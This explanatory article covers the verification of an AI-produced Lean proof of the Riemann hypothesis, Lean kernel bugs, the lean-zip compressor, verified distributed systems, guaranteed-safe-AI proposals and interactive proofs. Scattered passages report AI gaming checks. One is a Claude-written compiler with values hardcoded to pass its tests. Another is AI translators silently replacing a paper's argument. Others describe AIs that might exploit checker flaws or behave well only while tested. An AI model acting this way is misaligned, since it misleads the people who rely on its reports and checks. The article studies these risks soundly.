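Sutherland guarded against this by comparing 8,322 Mathlib files with the official versions, byte for byte. The communities also wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with a blank where the proof should be. Two independent programs confirmed that this statement, including the definitions it relies on, matches the theorem Alpöge's code proves.

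A dishonest or careless author can also assume the conclusion by declaring it as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Alpöge's theorems depend on three axioms, all standard in Lean. One, for example, allows choosing an element from any nonempty collection. Most of Mathlib depends on the same axioms.

### Is the proof valid? The flaw in Lean's kernel

Lean's kernel accepted all of Alpöge's files. But the kernel is itself a program, and four months earlier it had accepted a proof of a false statement.

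The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with the help of AI. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes how both Lean and nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it.

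The disproof worked only because the kernel had skipped part of its check on one unusual kind of definition. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a kernel with this flaw would accept a proof of anything. Lean's developers posted a repair within an hour of the report, according to Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, whom skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

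According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the independent checker nanoda did not have the kernel's flaw. Kumar had combined that flaw with an unrelated one in nanoda, which its developer had only just repaired. Butler and Finelli worried that separately written programs would fail together because programmers make similar mistakes. Here the mistakes were different, but someone could still design one proof to exploit both. An AI rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof might find such combinations without being asked.

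Lean's next release repaired several more kernel flaws. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, described a fault outside the kernel, in the way Lean handles text. The fault made Lean display a nonsensical short proof of Fermat's theorem as correct. Trusting a Lean check therefore means trusting the programs that compile and run the kernel, as well as the kernel itself. The fault affected version 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, so it mattered that other programs also checked the proof.

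Lean's developers responded by making it easy to run several checkers on the same proof. Lean exports the proof as plain data, which cannot run hidden code, and each checker examines that data. By October 2026 Lean included four checkers besides the official kernel, as de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

| Checker | How it came about | Result on Alpöge's proof |
|---|---|---|
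| Official kernel | Lean's developers wrote it in the language C++ | Accepted every file |
| nanoda | Independent program in the language Rust | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean, closely following the official kernel | Accepted every file, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps |
| con-leche | Claude wrote it in Lean, with a proof that it is consistent | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
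| con-ron | Rust translation of con-leche, with a proof that it follows the same method | Accepted |

Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradictions. The proof rules out programming mistakes of the kind Kumar exploited. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could still have a bug, which is why con-ron exists. It uses a different compiler, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug.

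Using con-leche as a check is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. Claude also wrote con-leche, though under close human supervision, so Anthropic's models supplied both the theorem and one of the programs that certified it. Neither point seems a serious weakness, because a false result would have to exploit a flaw in the official kernel, pass nanoda and lean4lean, and also exploit a flaw in con-leche that its consistency proof failed to rule out.

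An earlier version of con-leche declined Alpöge's proof because it could not handle one kind of definition in it. Failing to accept a valid proof is a failure of completeness and does not threaten soundness. For someone deciding whether to believe a theorem, this is better than a checker accepting an invalid proof. Con-leche's developers added support for that kind of definition, and all the checkers later accepted Sernau's shorter version in a single five-hour run.

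Finally, Lean's logic itself might contain a contradiction. Lean uses a form of type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced in the early twentieth century to block paradoxes such as the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate between set theory and a close relative of Lean's logic. Translating from type theory to set theory requires extra axioms about the existence of extremely large infinite sets. If set theory with these axioms is consistent, so is that type theory. A contradiction in ordinary set theory would undermine nearly all of mathematics, including proofs that people have understood for centuries.

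The remaining chance of an error is probably much smaller than for a long proof that only a few referees have read. Referees get tired and skip steps that look routine, and they cannot check an argument by five different methods in an afternoon.

### Does a formal proof vouch for a written one?

Many AI proofs come as a written paper with a Lean version, and people often take the Lean version as evidence that the paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that it may be no evidence at all. An AI that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, and it can do this by replacing the paper's argument with a better one without reporting the change.

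They demonstrated this with an easy theorem: the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Their written "proof" factored it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong. At *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but this product equals −1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean. The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted its proof even though the written one was wrong.

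Bastounis and colleagues also compared the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI had proved that a solution can become infinite in a finite time when a suitable force acts on the fluid. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's derivatives using another function's derivatives up to four orders higher. The closest Lean lemma uses derivatives up to five orders higher, so it proves less. Elsewhere the paper and the code establish different limits by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code does not confirm these steps, but they do not say that the paper is wrong. The code still proves its own final theorem, because that proof relies only on the code's own lemmas.

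They also argue on theoretical grounds that faithful translation is extremely hard. Written mathematics is full of ambiguities, and they show that resolving these in general is harder than the halting problem, deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. This rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but anyone can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, as they did.

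Torres points out that Alpöge's release avoided the problem because it had no written proof to match. Mathematicians are now writing explanations. An explanation can get a step wrong even though the Lean proof it describes is valid, so readers will have to check its argument separately.

### How far the explanation has come

The overall structure of the proof is fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes across very long ranges of numbers. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would eventually push these sums over the limit, so there can be none there. The zeta function's nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line, so there can be none to the left either.

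The estimate is the only difficult part of the proof. To obtain it, the proof repeatedly applies a theta lift, an operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. The number of repetitions is about the square root of the numbers under study, so for numbers around a million it is about a thousand. The argument also uses several other advanced parts of number theory, and few people know all of them equally well.

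Rubinstein has drafted a guide for human readers, with help from several AI models. The 265-page version of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from the estimate, but it reduces the estimate to thirteen further hypotheses and fully proves none of them. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) offered a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it also leaves the central arithmetic bound unproved. So people can now see how the hypothesis follows from the estimate, but not why the estimate holds. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Buzzard said in late November, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects distilling the ideas to take years.

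Mathematicians disagree about how much a proof that has not been explained is worth, but the theorem is already useful for testing whether a number is prime. In 1976 Gary Miller described a test that looks for a "witness", a smaller number that shows the number being tested is composite. Eric Bach later showed that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, every odd composite number *n* has a witness no larger than 2(ln *n*)². For each of the 135-digit factors of RSA-896, the test tries fewer than 200,000 candidates, which a computer can do in minutes. Before November, finding no witness in that range proved that a number was prime only if the hypothesis was true. Now it proves this without that condition, and the person running the test does not need to know why the hypothesis holds.

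The certificate is much less help to someone who wants to prove something new. Alpöge expects the same method to settle the extended Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions, but the certified theorems alone do not make this more likely. To judge whether the method will carry over, a mathematician has to know which steps depend on special features of Dirichlet L-functions, and nobody has yet explained the steps that matter most. An AI might extend the method without that explanation, since Sernau and colleagues reworked the whole proof with Claude before anyone could explain it, but the new theorem would need its own certificate.

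## Verified software: what a proof about a program leaves out

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so people can write a program in it and then prove theorems about that program. A power cut or a malicious file can make a claim about a running program false, which can't happen to a claim about numbers such as the Riemann hypothesis. A proof about a program therefore has to assume something about the physical machine that runs it and the input it takes from strangers.

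### The lean-zip theorem

Early in 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit organization that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib in Lean. Zlib is a widely used compression library, which other programs call to make data smaller and later restore it. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, reports that Claude worked with little human guidance and had no special training in proving theorems. It wrote a readable version of the library, lean-zip, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. The main theorem states that for all data *d* smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about 1.07 billion) and every compression level *l*,

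decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*

In other words, decompressing a compressed file always succeeds and returns exactly the original.

No amount of testing could establish this. There are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte files, and the number of possible 100-byte files has 241 digits. A proof can cover them all because its steps hold whatever the file contains.

A much simpler compressor shows how. Suppose it replaces each run of a repeated letter with its length and the letter, so that "aaaabb" becomes "4a2b". An empty file has no runs and comes back empty. Suppose the program restores every file with *k* runs. A file with *k* + 1 runs is one run followed by a file with *k* runs. The program turns the first number and letter back into the first run, and by assumption it restores the rest. So it restores every file with *k* + 1 runs too. Since it works for zero runs, it works for one,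 then two, and so on for every file. Zlib's method is more complicated because it replaces repeated passages with references to earlier copies and gives common symbols shorter codes.

Senjak (2018) had already written a compressor for the same format in the proof assistant Coq and proved that decompression reverses it, but had difficulties with memory and running time. The 2026 effort was new because a general-purpose AI did nearly all the work.

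The size limit came from the way Claude wrote the proof. To guarantee that a procedure would stop, Claude capped its number of steps, a technique called "fuel", and chose a cap large enough for files under the limit. Larger files may also work, but the theorem does not cover them. In a March talk, de Moura (2026, *Lean*) displayed this theorem and described the code as proved "For every possible input", which slightly overstated the result. By June, according to slides from Lean (2026), a new version of the theorem had replaced the fixed limit with one that the user sets.

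### What the theorem does not require

De Moura argues that a proof is much harder to cheat than a test. Claude agents had recently written a C compiler, and he found that it contained fixed values that served only to pass its tests. A program cannot satisfy a theorem about a billion bytes of arbitrary data by memorizing answers.

But a program can satisfy a theorem without being useful. If the compressor and the decompressor both return their input unchanged, decompressing a "compressed" file always gives back the original, so the pair satisfies the equation without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't require the compressed file to be in zlib's format. The evidence that other programs can read lean-zip's files comes partly from zlib's tests, which Claude's version passed.

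The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip has compressed. An attacker will send a file that no compressor produced, and the theorem does not determine what the decompressor should do with it.

One remedy is a stronger specification. De Moura suggests writing a slow, simple program that is obviously correct, then having an AI write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same result. Morrison's project was doing this for a faster version of lean-zip. A person still has to read the simple program and check that it does what they want.

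### 105 million attempts to break it

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer let Claude attack lean-zip over a weekend in April 2026. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not see that the code was verified and give up. Claude then used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried 105,823,818 inputs. Claude also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib.

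It found no memory faults in the library's Lean code, but found two faults elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. Claude had proved nothing about that part when it wrote the library. A ZIP file states how much compressed data it contains, and lean-zip used that figure without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte file could state that it contained several billion gigabytes, and lean-zip would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The ordinary unzip program checks the figure first.

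The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for every Lean program while it runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. Computers usually store such numbers in 64 bits, so a total of 2⁶⁴ or more wraps around to zero, like a car's odometer. If a file claimed to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime calculated

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23

It therefore reserved 23 bytes and then let the program write far more, overwriting whatever was next in memory. Attackers often use such faults to take control of a computer. This one affected every version of Lean 4 until then, and a fix came out on 14 April.

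The experiment is better evidence about Lean as a language than about the theorem. Lean prevents most memory faults in any program written entirely in it, with or without a proof, and Claude tested mainly for crashes, not for files that came back altered. Both faults Claude found were outside the proof. One was in the archive reader, which had no specification, and the other was in the runtime, which was part of the trusted base. Lean's kernel was also part of that base, and a flaw in it in July led Openwall (2026), a security site, to warn people who rely on Lean-checked software from untrusted authors.

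### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The most detailed study of where verified software fails is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These research systems keep copies of the same data on several computers, so that a service can continue when one crashes. The computers keep the copies consistent by exchanging messages according to a set of rules, called a protocol. Programmers often make mistakes when implementing such protocols, so all three systems came with machine-checked proofs.

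The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
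| Verification tools | 3 | When the proving program crashed, IronFleet's tools could report that the code had passed |
| The protocols themselves | 0 | None found in more than eight months |

Most of the bugs came from a false assumption about the program's environment. Chapar's proof, for example, was valid for a reliable network, but Chapar's servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. When the network delivered an old update twice, a server applied it again and could overwrite newer data.

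Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of its code to switch off the detection of repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification, although a request to add 1 to a counter could now add 2. IronFleet's developers knew that the specification did not cover repeated requests and did not consider the omission a bug, because they understood the required property differently. The original program did detect repeated requests, but users would have been wrong to think the proof guaranteed this.

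One crash happened in code that Coq had generated from a verified program. A function in Verdi listed the updates that a lagging server had missed, calling itself once for each. Every call used some of the stack, a limited area of memory. When a server had missed more than 500,000 updates, the function used up the stack and the program crashed. The function was still mathematically correct, because the mathematics didn't include a limit on the stack.

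The absence of protocol bugs is strong evidence that the proofs were useful. Fonseca and colleagues also looked at a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without such proofs. They found 12 protocol bugs among the 555 reported, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. But they had searched the verified systems specifically for protocol bugs and found none.

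*Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) takes a less favorable view. It points out that none of the three verification projects reported finding a mistake in the original protocols, and it describes the bugs as faults in the projects' own specifications and proofs. The first point is fair, but the second is mostly wrong, since 11 of the 16 bugs were in the connecting code or the software beneath it. The proofs were meant to keep mistakes out of new implementations, and they seem to have done so.

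Compilers show a similar pattern. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study that tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a formally verified compiler. According to kirancodes.me, the study found bugs in an unverified part of CompCert but none in its verified optimization steps.

### A proof is about a model

A proof about a program is about a mathematical model of the program and its surroundings. The theorem is certain to hold for the model, but users also need the model to match the real system. In Chapar's model the network was reliable, and in Verdi's the stack was unlimited. Rechecking the proofs with any number of independent programs would not have revealed either mistake.

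Proofs about programs often leave out timing. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library that produces the right output but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others. An attacker who measures the delays can work out the key. A proof that the output is right does not rule this out. The specification also has to require that the branches the program takes and its use of memory do not depend on the key, and the model of the program has to represent both in enough detail to express that requirement.

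Misuse is harder to specify. Lean-zip will compress a stolen database as correctly as any other file. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) suggest proving that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, a requirement they consider quite easy to specify. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so the theorem could be true while the thief reads the owner's files.

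Engineers can often fix a gap in what a proof covers once someone discovers it. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise to published statistics so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data was included. The mathematics usually assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them, and an attack exploited the rounding to recover private information. The slides from Lean describe SampCert, a set of programs for generating the noise with more than 12,000 lines of proof. Its proofs cover programs that can actually run and don't rely on that false assumption. Amazon uses SampCert in a data-sharing service.

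### Requiring a safety proof from an untrusted AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this method far beyond software. They propose requiring an AI to attach a formal safety proof to any program or action that could be dangerous. A DNA synthesizer, for example, would not make a sequence without a proof. People would write the safety requirements with AI assistance, and the AI could write the code and the proof but not the proof checker.

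Proofs are attractive because nobody would have to trust or understand the AI, only the proof checker, which can be very simple. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line checker that can check proofs in ordinary mathematics. However intelligent an AI is, it cannot validly prove a false theorem or do the impossible. A proof would therefore also protect against an AI that was trying to deceive people, while a test might not, because the AI could behave well during the test and badly afterwards.

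They also argue that nothing less than a proof is enough. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that if a statement is true in every situation consistent with some axioms, it has a proof from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, it fails in at least one such situation, and a hostile AI might find a way to bring it about. The logic is correct, but the argument depends on the axioms describing the world accurately. If the axioms leave out a way for the system to fail, a dangerous system can have a valid proof of safety.

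Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, deal with this more directly by making the description of the world a separate part of the proposal. Their paper has 17 authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe AI system, in their sense, needs three things:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain the predictions are
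- a safety specification, which states exactly which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not

People don't need to understand how the AI works, because the proof can be about its output alone. Ideally they should be able to understand the world model, since they have to judge whether it is right. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that was learned from data and that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked rank higher, and models derived from the laws of physics rank above those.

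They use bridges to argue for theory as well as tests. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, compared with below 0.4% per decade today. They attribute the improvement to a deeper understanding of engineering. They also note that OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

### The objection that nobody can write the model

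Dickson set out the main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Physics, chemistry and biology lack complete formal rules from which a computer could derive what will happen. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, such as the state of every relevant cell in a person's body. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that supporters of formal verification mostly dismiss them.

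Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimating that proofs about biological safety would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Researchers do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and a proof would also need quantum chemistry on a scale far beyond what is now possible. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but does not think it can replace other work on AI safety.

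Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step of a plan. If a proof shows that a plan of *n* steps is safe according to the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. The calculation is sound, but someone has to justify the value of ε. If that value comes from tests, it has the same limits as any other test result.

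Their second reply is that an AI can only carry out complicated, dangerous plans if it can predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing for accidents than for deliberate attacks, because accidents don't require accurate prediction. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health, for example, harmed patients with fialuridine without having predicted what it would do.

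Their last reply is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because if Chapar's users had read that its proof assumed a reliable network, they could have asked whether theirs was reliable. But users can only question the assumptions they know about, and a model's most dangerous omission may be something nobody has thought of.

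### What has happened since 2025

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hardest steps were writing programs that meet a specification and proving that they do. AI has since made rapid progress on both. The slides from Lean report that researchers, with Claude's help, completed 39,000 lines of verified theory for the programming language Move in 27 working days. They had expected the work to take five or six months without AI. They still had to think of the newer proof strategies themselves. The programming blog ImperialViolet (2026) describes a Zstandard decompressor written in Lean to try out language models as proof writers.

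The largest public test of the idea of guaranteed safe AI is the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple led. ARIA planned to pay a team to develop the machine-learning methods the programme would need, but cancelled that plan in November 2025, shortly before applications closed (ARIA, 2025). Its staff had concluded that ordinary progress in AI would probably soon provide many of the needed abilities, and they thought that probably no applicant would be worth funding.

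The programme put more effort into its software tools for writing models and checking proofs. In 2026, under new leadership, it began to move towards applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* names cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first areas, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* also lists balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. In most of these areas people built the system and know its rules, so they can write much of the model themselves. Even the medical example involves designing a trial rather than proving that a drug would pass it.

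Tegmark's foundation has also started with software. It is working with the messaging service Signal and Lean's developers to verify Signal's encryption protocol and the program that implements it. None of this work answers Dickson's objection, because none of it requires a formal model of a human body or a society.

### A proof that a new molecule is harmless

Tegmark and Omohundro do eventually want proofs about the human body. In their proposal, an AI that designs biological molecules would produce only those that are provably safe for humans. Suppose an AI offers a new pill with such a proof.

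The proof needs a specification. It might require that no adult who takes up to 50 milligrams of the drug a day for ten years has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm from it. "Serious harm" then needs an exact definition. A list of diseases would omit any that nobody had thought of, so the specification might instead require every organ to keep working within stated limits. It would also have to cover the patients' future children, because diethylstilbestrol mainly harmed the children of women who took it while pregnant.

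To predict what the pill does, the world model must describe where the molecule goes in the body, what the liver turns it into, which other molecules it and its products attach to, and what happens as a result over ten years. It must also describe how all this varies with people's genes, illnesses and other medicines. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on details of human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws, so researchers would have to infer them from data.

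The drug fialuridine entered patients' mitochondria through a transporter, hENT1, that mouse mitochondria lack. An AI that had built its world model from the mouse experiments would have missed this detail. It could have given a valid proof that six months of treatment was safe, and every proof checker would have accepted it even though the treatment killed patients.

To rule out this harm correctly for another drug, the model would have to include the mechanism of the harm: the transporter, the enzyme that copies mitochondrial DNA, and the weeks a liver cell takes to run short of energy. Doctors could use the proof without understanding the mechanism, but whoever vouched for the model would need good evidence that it was right. The same model could then be used for many drugs, so this knowledge would be more useful than an explanation of one pill.

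A more cautious model could assume that the pill might affect any poorly understood protein in any way. This would avoid a false proof of safety, but the verifier could then hardly ever prove a drug safe, because it could not rule out a fatal effect.

Alternatively, an AI could learn the world model from data, and people could trust it because of its record. Suppose it had correctly predicted whether each of 300 earlier drugs was safe. By the rule of three, we could be 95% confident that its error rate for similar drugs was below about 1 in 100. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 drugs, far more than doctors have ever prescribed. And a drug that causes harm in a new way might not be similar to the earlier ones, so the limit might not apply to it.

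A proof can do much more for a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein. The specification might be that the software never commands a faster flow than the doctor has set, and engineers know every part of the pump that the model must describe. The proof would still assume that the motor turns at the commanded speed, but the manufacturer can test that on each pump before shipping it.

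## Interactive proofs: questioning a prover that knows more than the checker

The proof for a drug pump is a certificate, so a verifier can check it without contacting whoever wrote it. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares this to reading a proof in a book. In an interactive proof, the verifier also asks the prover questions. Because the prover cannot predict them, the verifier can check some claims that have no known short written proof.

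In a test that works like the cola test, a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The verifier holds the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A lying prover can only guess, so the chance of passing *k* rounds is 1 in 2ᵏ. The verifier never learns which ball is red, so this is also a zero-knowledge proof. A verifier can also use random questions to check calculations far too long to repeat.

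### Sum-check: one random point in place of a long sum

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol around 1990. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial's values over every combination of zeros and ones. Take

*g*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* + 2*x* + 1

and do all arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17, so that 27 counts as 10. The values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 1, 1, 3 and 4, and they add up to 9. A verifier who could not afford to add them up could still check the prover's claim of 9:

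1. The prover adds up over *y* only and leaves the first variable open. This gives *g*(X, 0) + *g*(X, 1) = 5X + 2, which the prover sends. The verifier checks that its values at X = 0 and X = 1, which are 2 and 7, add up to 9.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 16, say 5. At X = 5 the message gives 27, or 10, so the prover must now show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 10.
3. The prover sends *g*(5, Y) = 5Y + 11. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 11 and 16, add up to 27, or 10.
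4. The verifier picks another random number, say 3. At Y = 3 the message gives 26, or 9. The verifier calculates *g*(5, 3) from the formula, also gets 9, and accepts.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the sum is 10. The true first message, 5X + 2, would expose the lie, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. The prover has to send something else, such as 6X + 2, whose values add up to 10. The two expressions agree only at X = 0, so unless the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover has another false claim to defend. If the verifier picks 5, the false message gives 15, while the true value is 10. The prover can defend the 15 with a second false message, such as 10Y + 11, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 15. If the verifier then picks 3, that message gives 7, but the verifier calculates *g*(5, 3) = 9 and rejects the claim.

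Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each round gives the liar at most 1 chance in 17 of getting back to a true claim. The chance of escaping over both rounds is at most 2/17, or about 12%. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) explains that the same argument limits the chance to *nd*/*q* for *n* variables with exponents no higher than *d* and arithmetic modulo a prime *q*. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) describes a machine-checked proof that the protocol is sound.

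A larger prime makes the error negligible. With 60 variables, exponents up to 3 and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, a lying prover goes undetected less than once in 10 quadrillion attempts. The full sum has more than a billion billion terms, but the verifier only checks 60 short messages and calculates *g* once.

The prover must send each message before learning the next random number. A prover who knew that the verifier would pick 5 could send 3X + 12. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to the false sum of 10, and its value at 5 is also 10, which is the correct value there. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the protocol, and the verifier would accept the false sum.

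### IP = PSPACE

Sum-check can also prove that something does not exist, which is often hard with an ordinary certificate. Suppose a puzzle asks for true-or-false values of *x* and *y* that satisfy all three of "*x* or *y*", "not *x*" and "not *y*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial (*x* + *y* − *xy*)(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) equals 1 for a solution and 0 for any other combination. Its sum over all combinations is the number of solutions, so a prover can show that there are none by proving that the sum is 0. The same method works for a puzzle with 60 unknowns, provided the prime is larger than the number of combinations.

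Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an interactive proof in which the verifier's work is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. On a large board, the best known methods could take longer than the age of the universe.

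According to the theorem, a weak verifier can check the answer to any of these problems with as small a chance of error as they like, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and wants to deceive them. The verifier can be practically certain that the first player wins without knowing why.

But the theorem does not supply a prover, and an honest one may need an impossibly long calculation to answer the questions. Researchers later designed "doubly efficient" proofs for narrower classes of problems. In these proofs, the prover's work is feasible and the verifier's is much smaller. Engineers can also use interactive proofs to check designs. A model checker is a program that looks for states a design should never reach, and *iSMC* (2026) presents one whose results can be certified interactively.

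### Making a mostly correct program reliable

Sum-check needs a prover that can answer unusual questions, but many programs can do only one job. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way to get reliable answers from such a program without reading it, even if it is sometimes wrong. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains the method.

Suppose a program takes a number below 700 and gives its remainder after division by 7. It is wrong on 1% of inputs, including 100, and running it on 100 again repeats the error. The user instead picks a random number below 700, such as 437, and finds the number that brings it to 100 when added, wrapping around to 0 after 699. That number is 363, because 437 + 363 is 800, which is 100 more than 700. The program gives remainders of 3 for 437 and 6 for 363. These add up to 9, which leaves a remainder of 2, the correct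 answer for 100.

Each number in the pair is, on its own, equally likely to be any number below 700. The program therefore gets each one wrong 1% of the time, and at least 98% of pairs give the right answer. If the user tries eleven random pairs and takes the most common result, the chance of an error is below 1 in 30 million. This is true for every input, including those the program always gets wrong.

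The user still has to know that the program is usually right. By the rule of three, testing 300 random inputs without finding an error puts the error rate below about 1%, but this requires knowing the correct answers. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's self-test avoids this requirement by checking whether the program's answers are consistent with each other. For example, the remainders for 437 and 363 should add up to the remainder for 100. A program that always answers 0 would pass this test, so a second test checks that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the remainder.

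Warmbrand gives exact numbers for a program that multiplies two numbers and takes the remainder. To limit the chance of a misleading result to one in a million, the user needs about 17,500 rounds of the first test and 500 of the second. If the program passes, it is wrong on less than 1/16 of inputs. The user can then run 166 rounds of correction, each calling the program four times, to get the right answer for any input, with another one-in-a-million chance of error.

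An ordinary test only supports a claim about the average input, so an attacker can look for the exceptions. Self-correction removes this weakness, but only for problems that are randomly self-reducible, meaning that the answer for any one input is easy to work out from the answers for random inputs. Multiplying whole numbers or matrices has this property. Medicine and driving lack it, because nobody can calculate how a drug will affect one patient from its effects on randomly chosen others, or deduce from randomly chosen miles of driving what a car will do at a stopped school bus.

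The method also assumes that the program always gives the same answer to the same input. A program that counted its calls could answer correctly during the self-test and incorrectly afterwards.

### A neural network that proves its answers

The user of an AI model that is right 99% of the time still doesn't know whether a particular answer is wrong. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) propose training what they call a self-proving model, which proves each answer to a fixed verifier. The verifier is an ordinary program that people have written and analysed. Its soundness does not depend on the model's training, so it rejects wrong answers from any model, even one designed to deceive it.

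They tried this on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and the certificate is a pair of multipliers, 1 and −1, because

1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53

The verifier checks this sum and confirms that 53 divides both numbers, since 212 is 4 × 53 and 159 is 3 × 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger. A claim of 51 fails because 51 does not divide 212. A claim of 1 passes the division check, but no whole-number multiples of 212 and 159 add up to 1, because every such sum is a multiple of 53.

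Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The model was small, with 6.3 million adjustable values. They tested it on 1,000 pairs it had not seen.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
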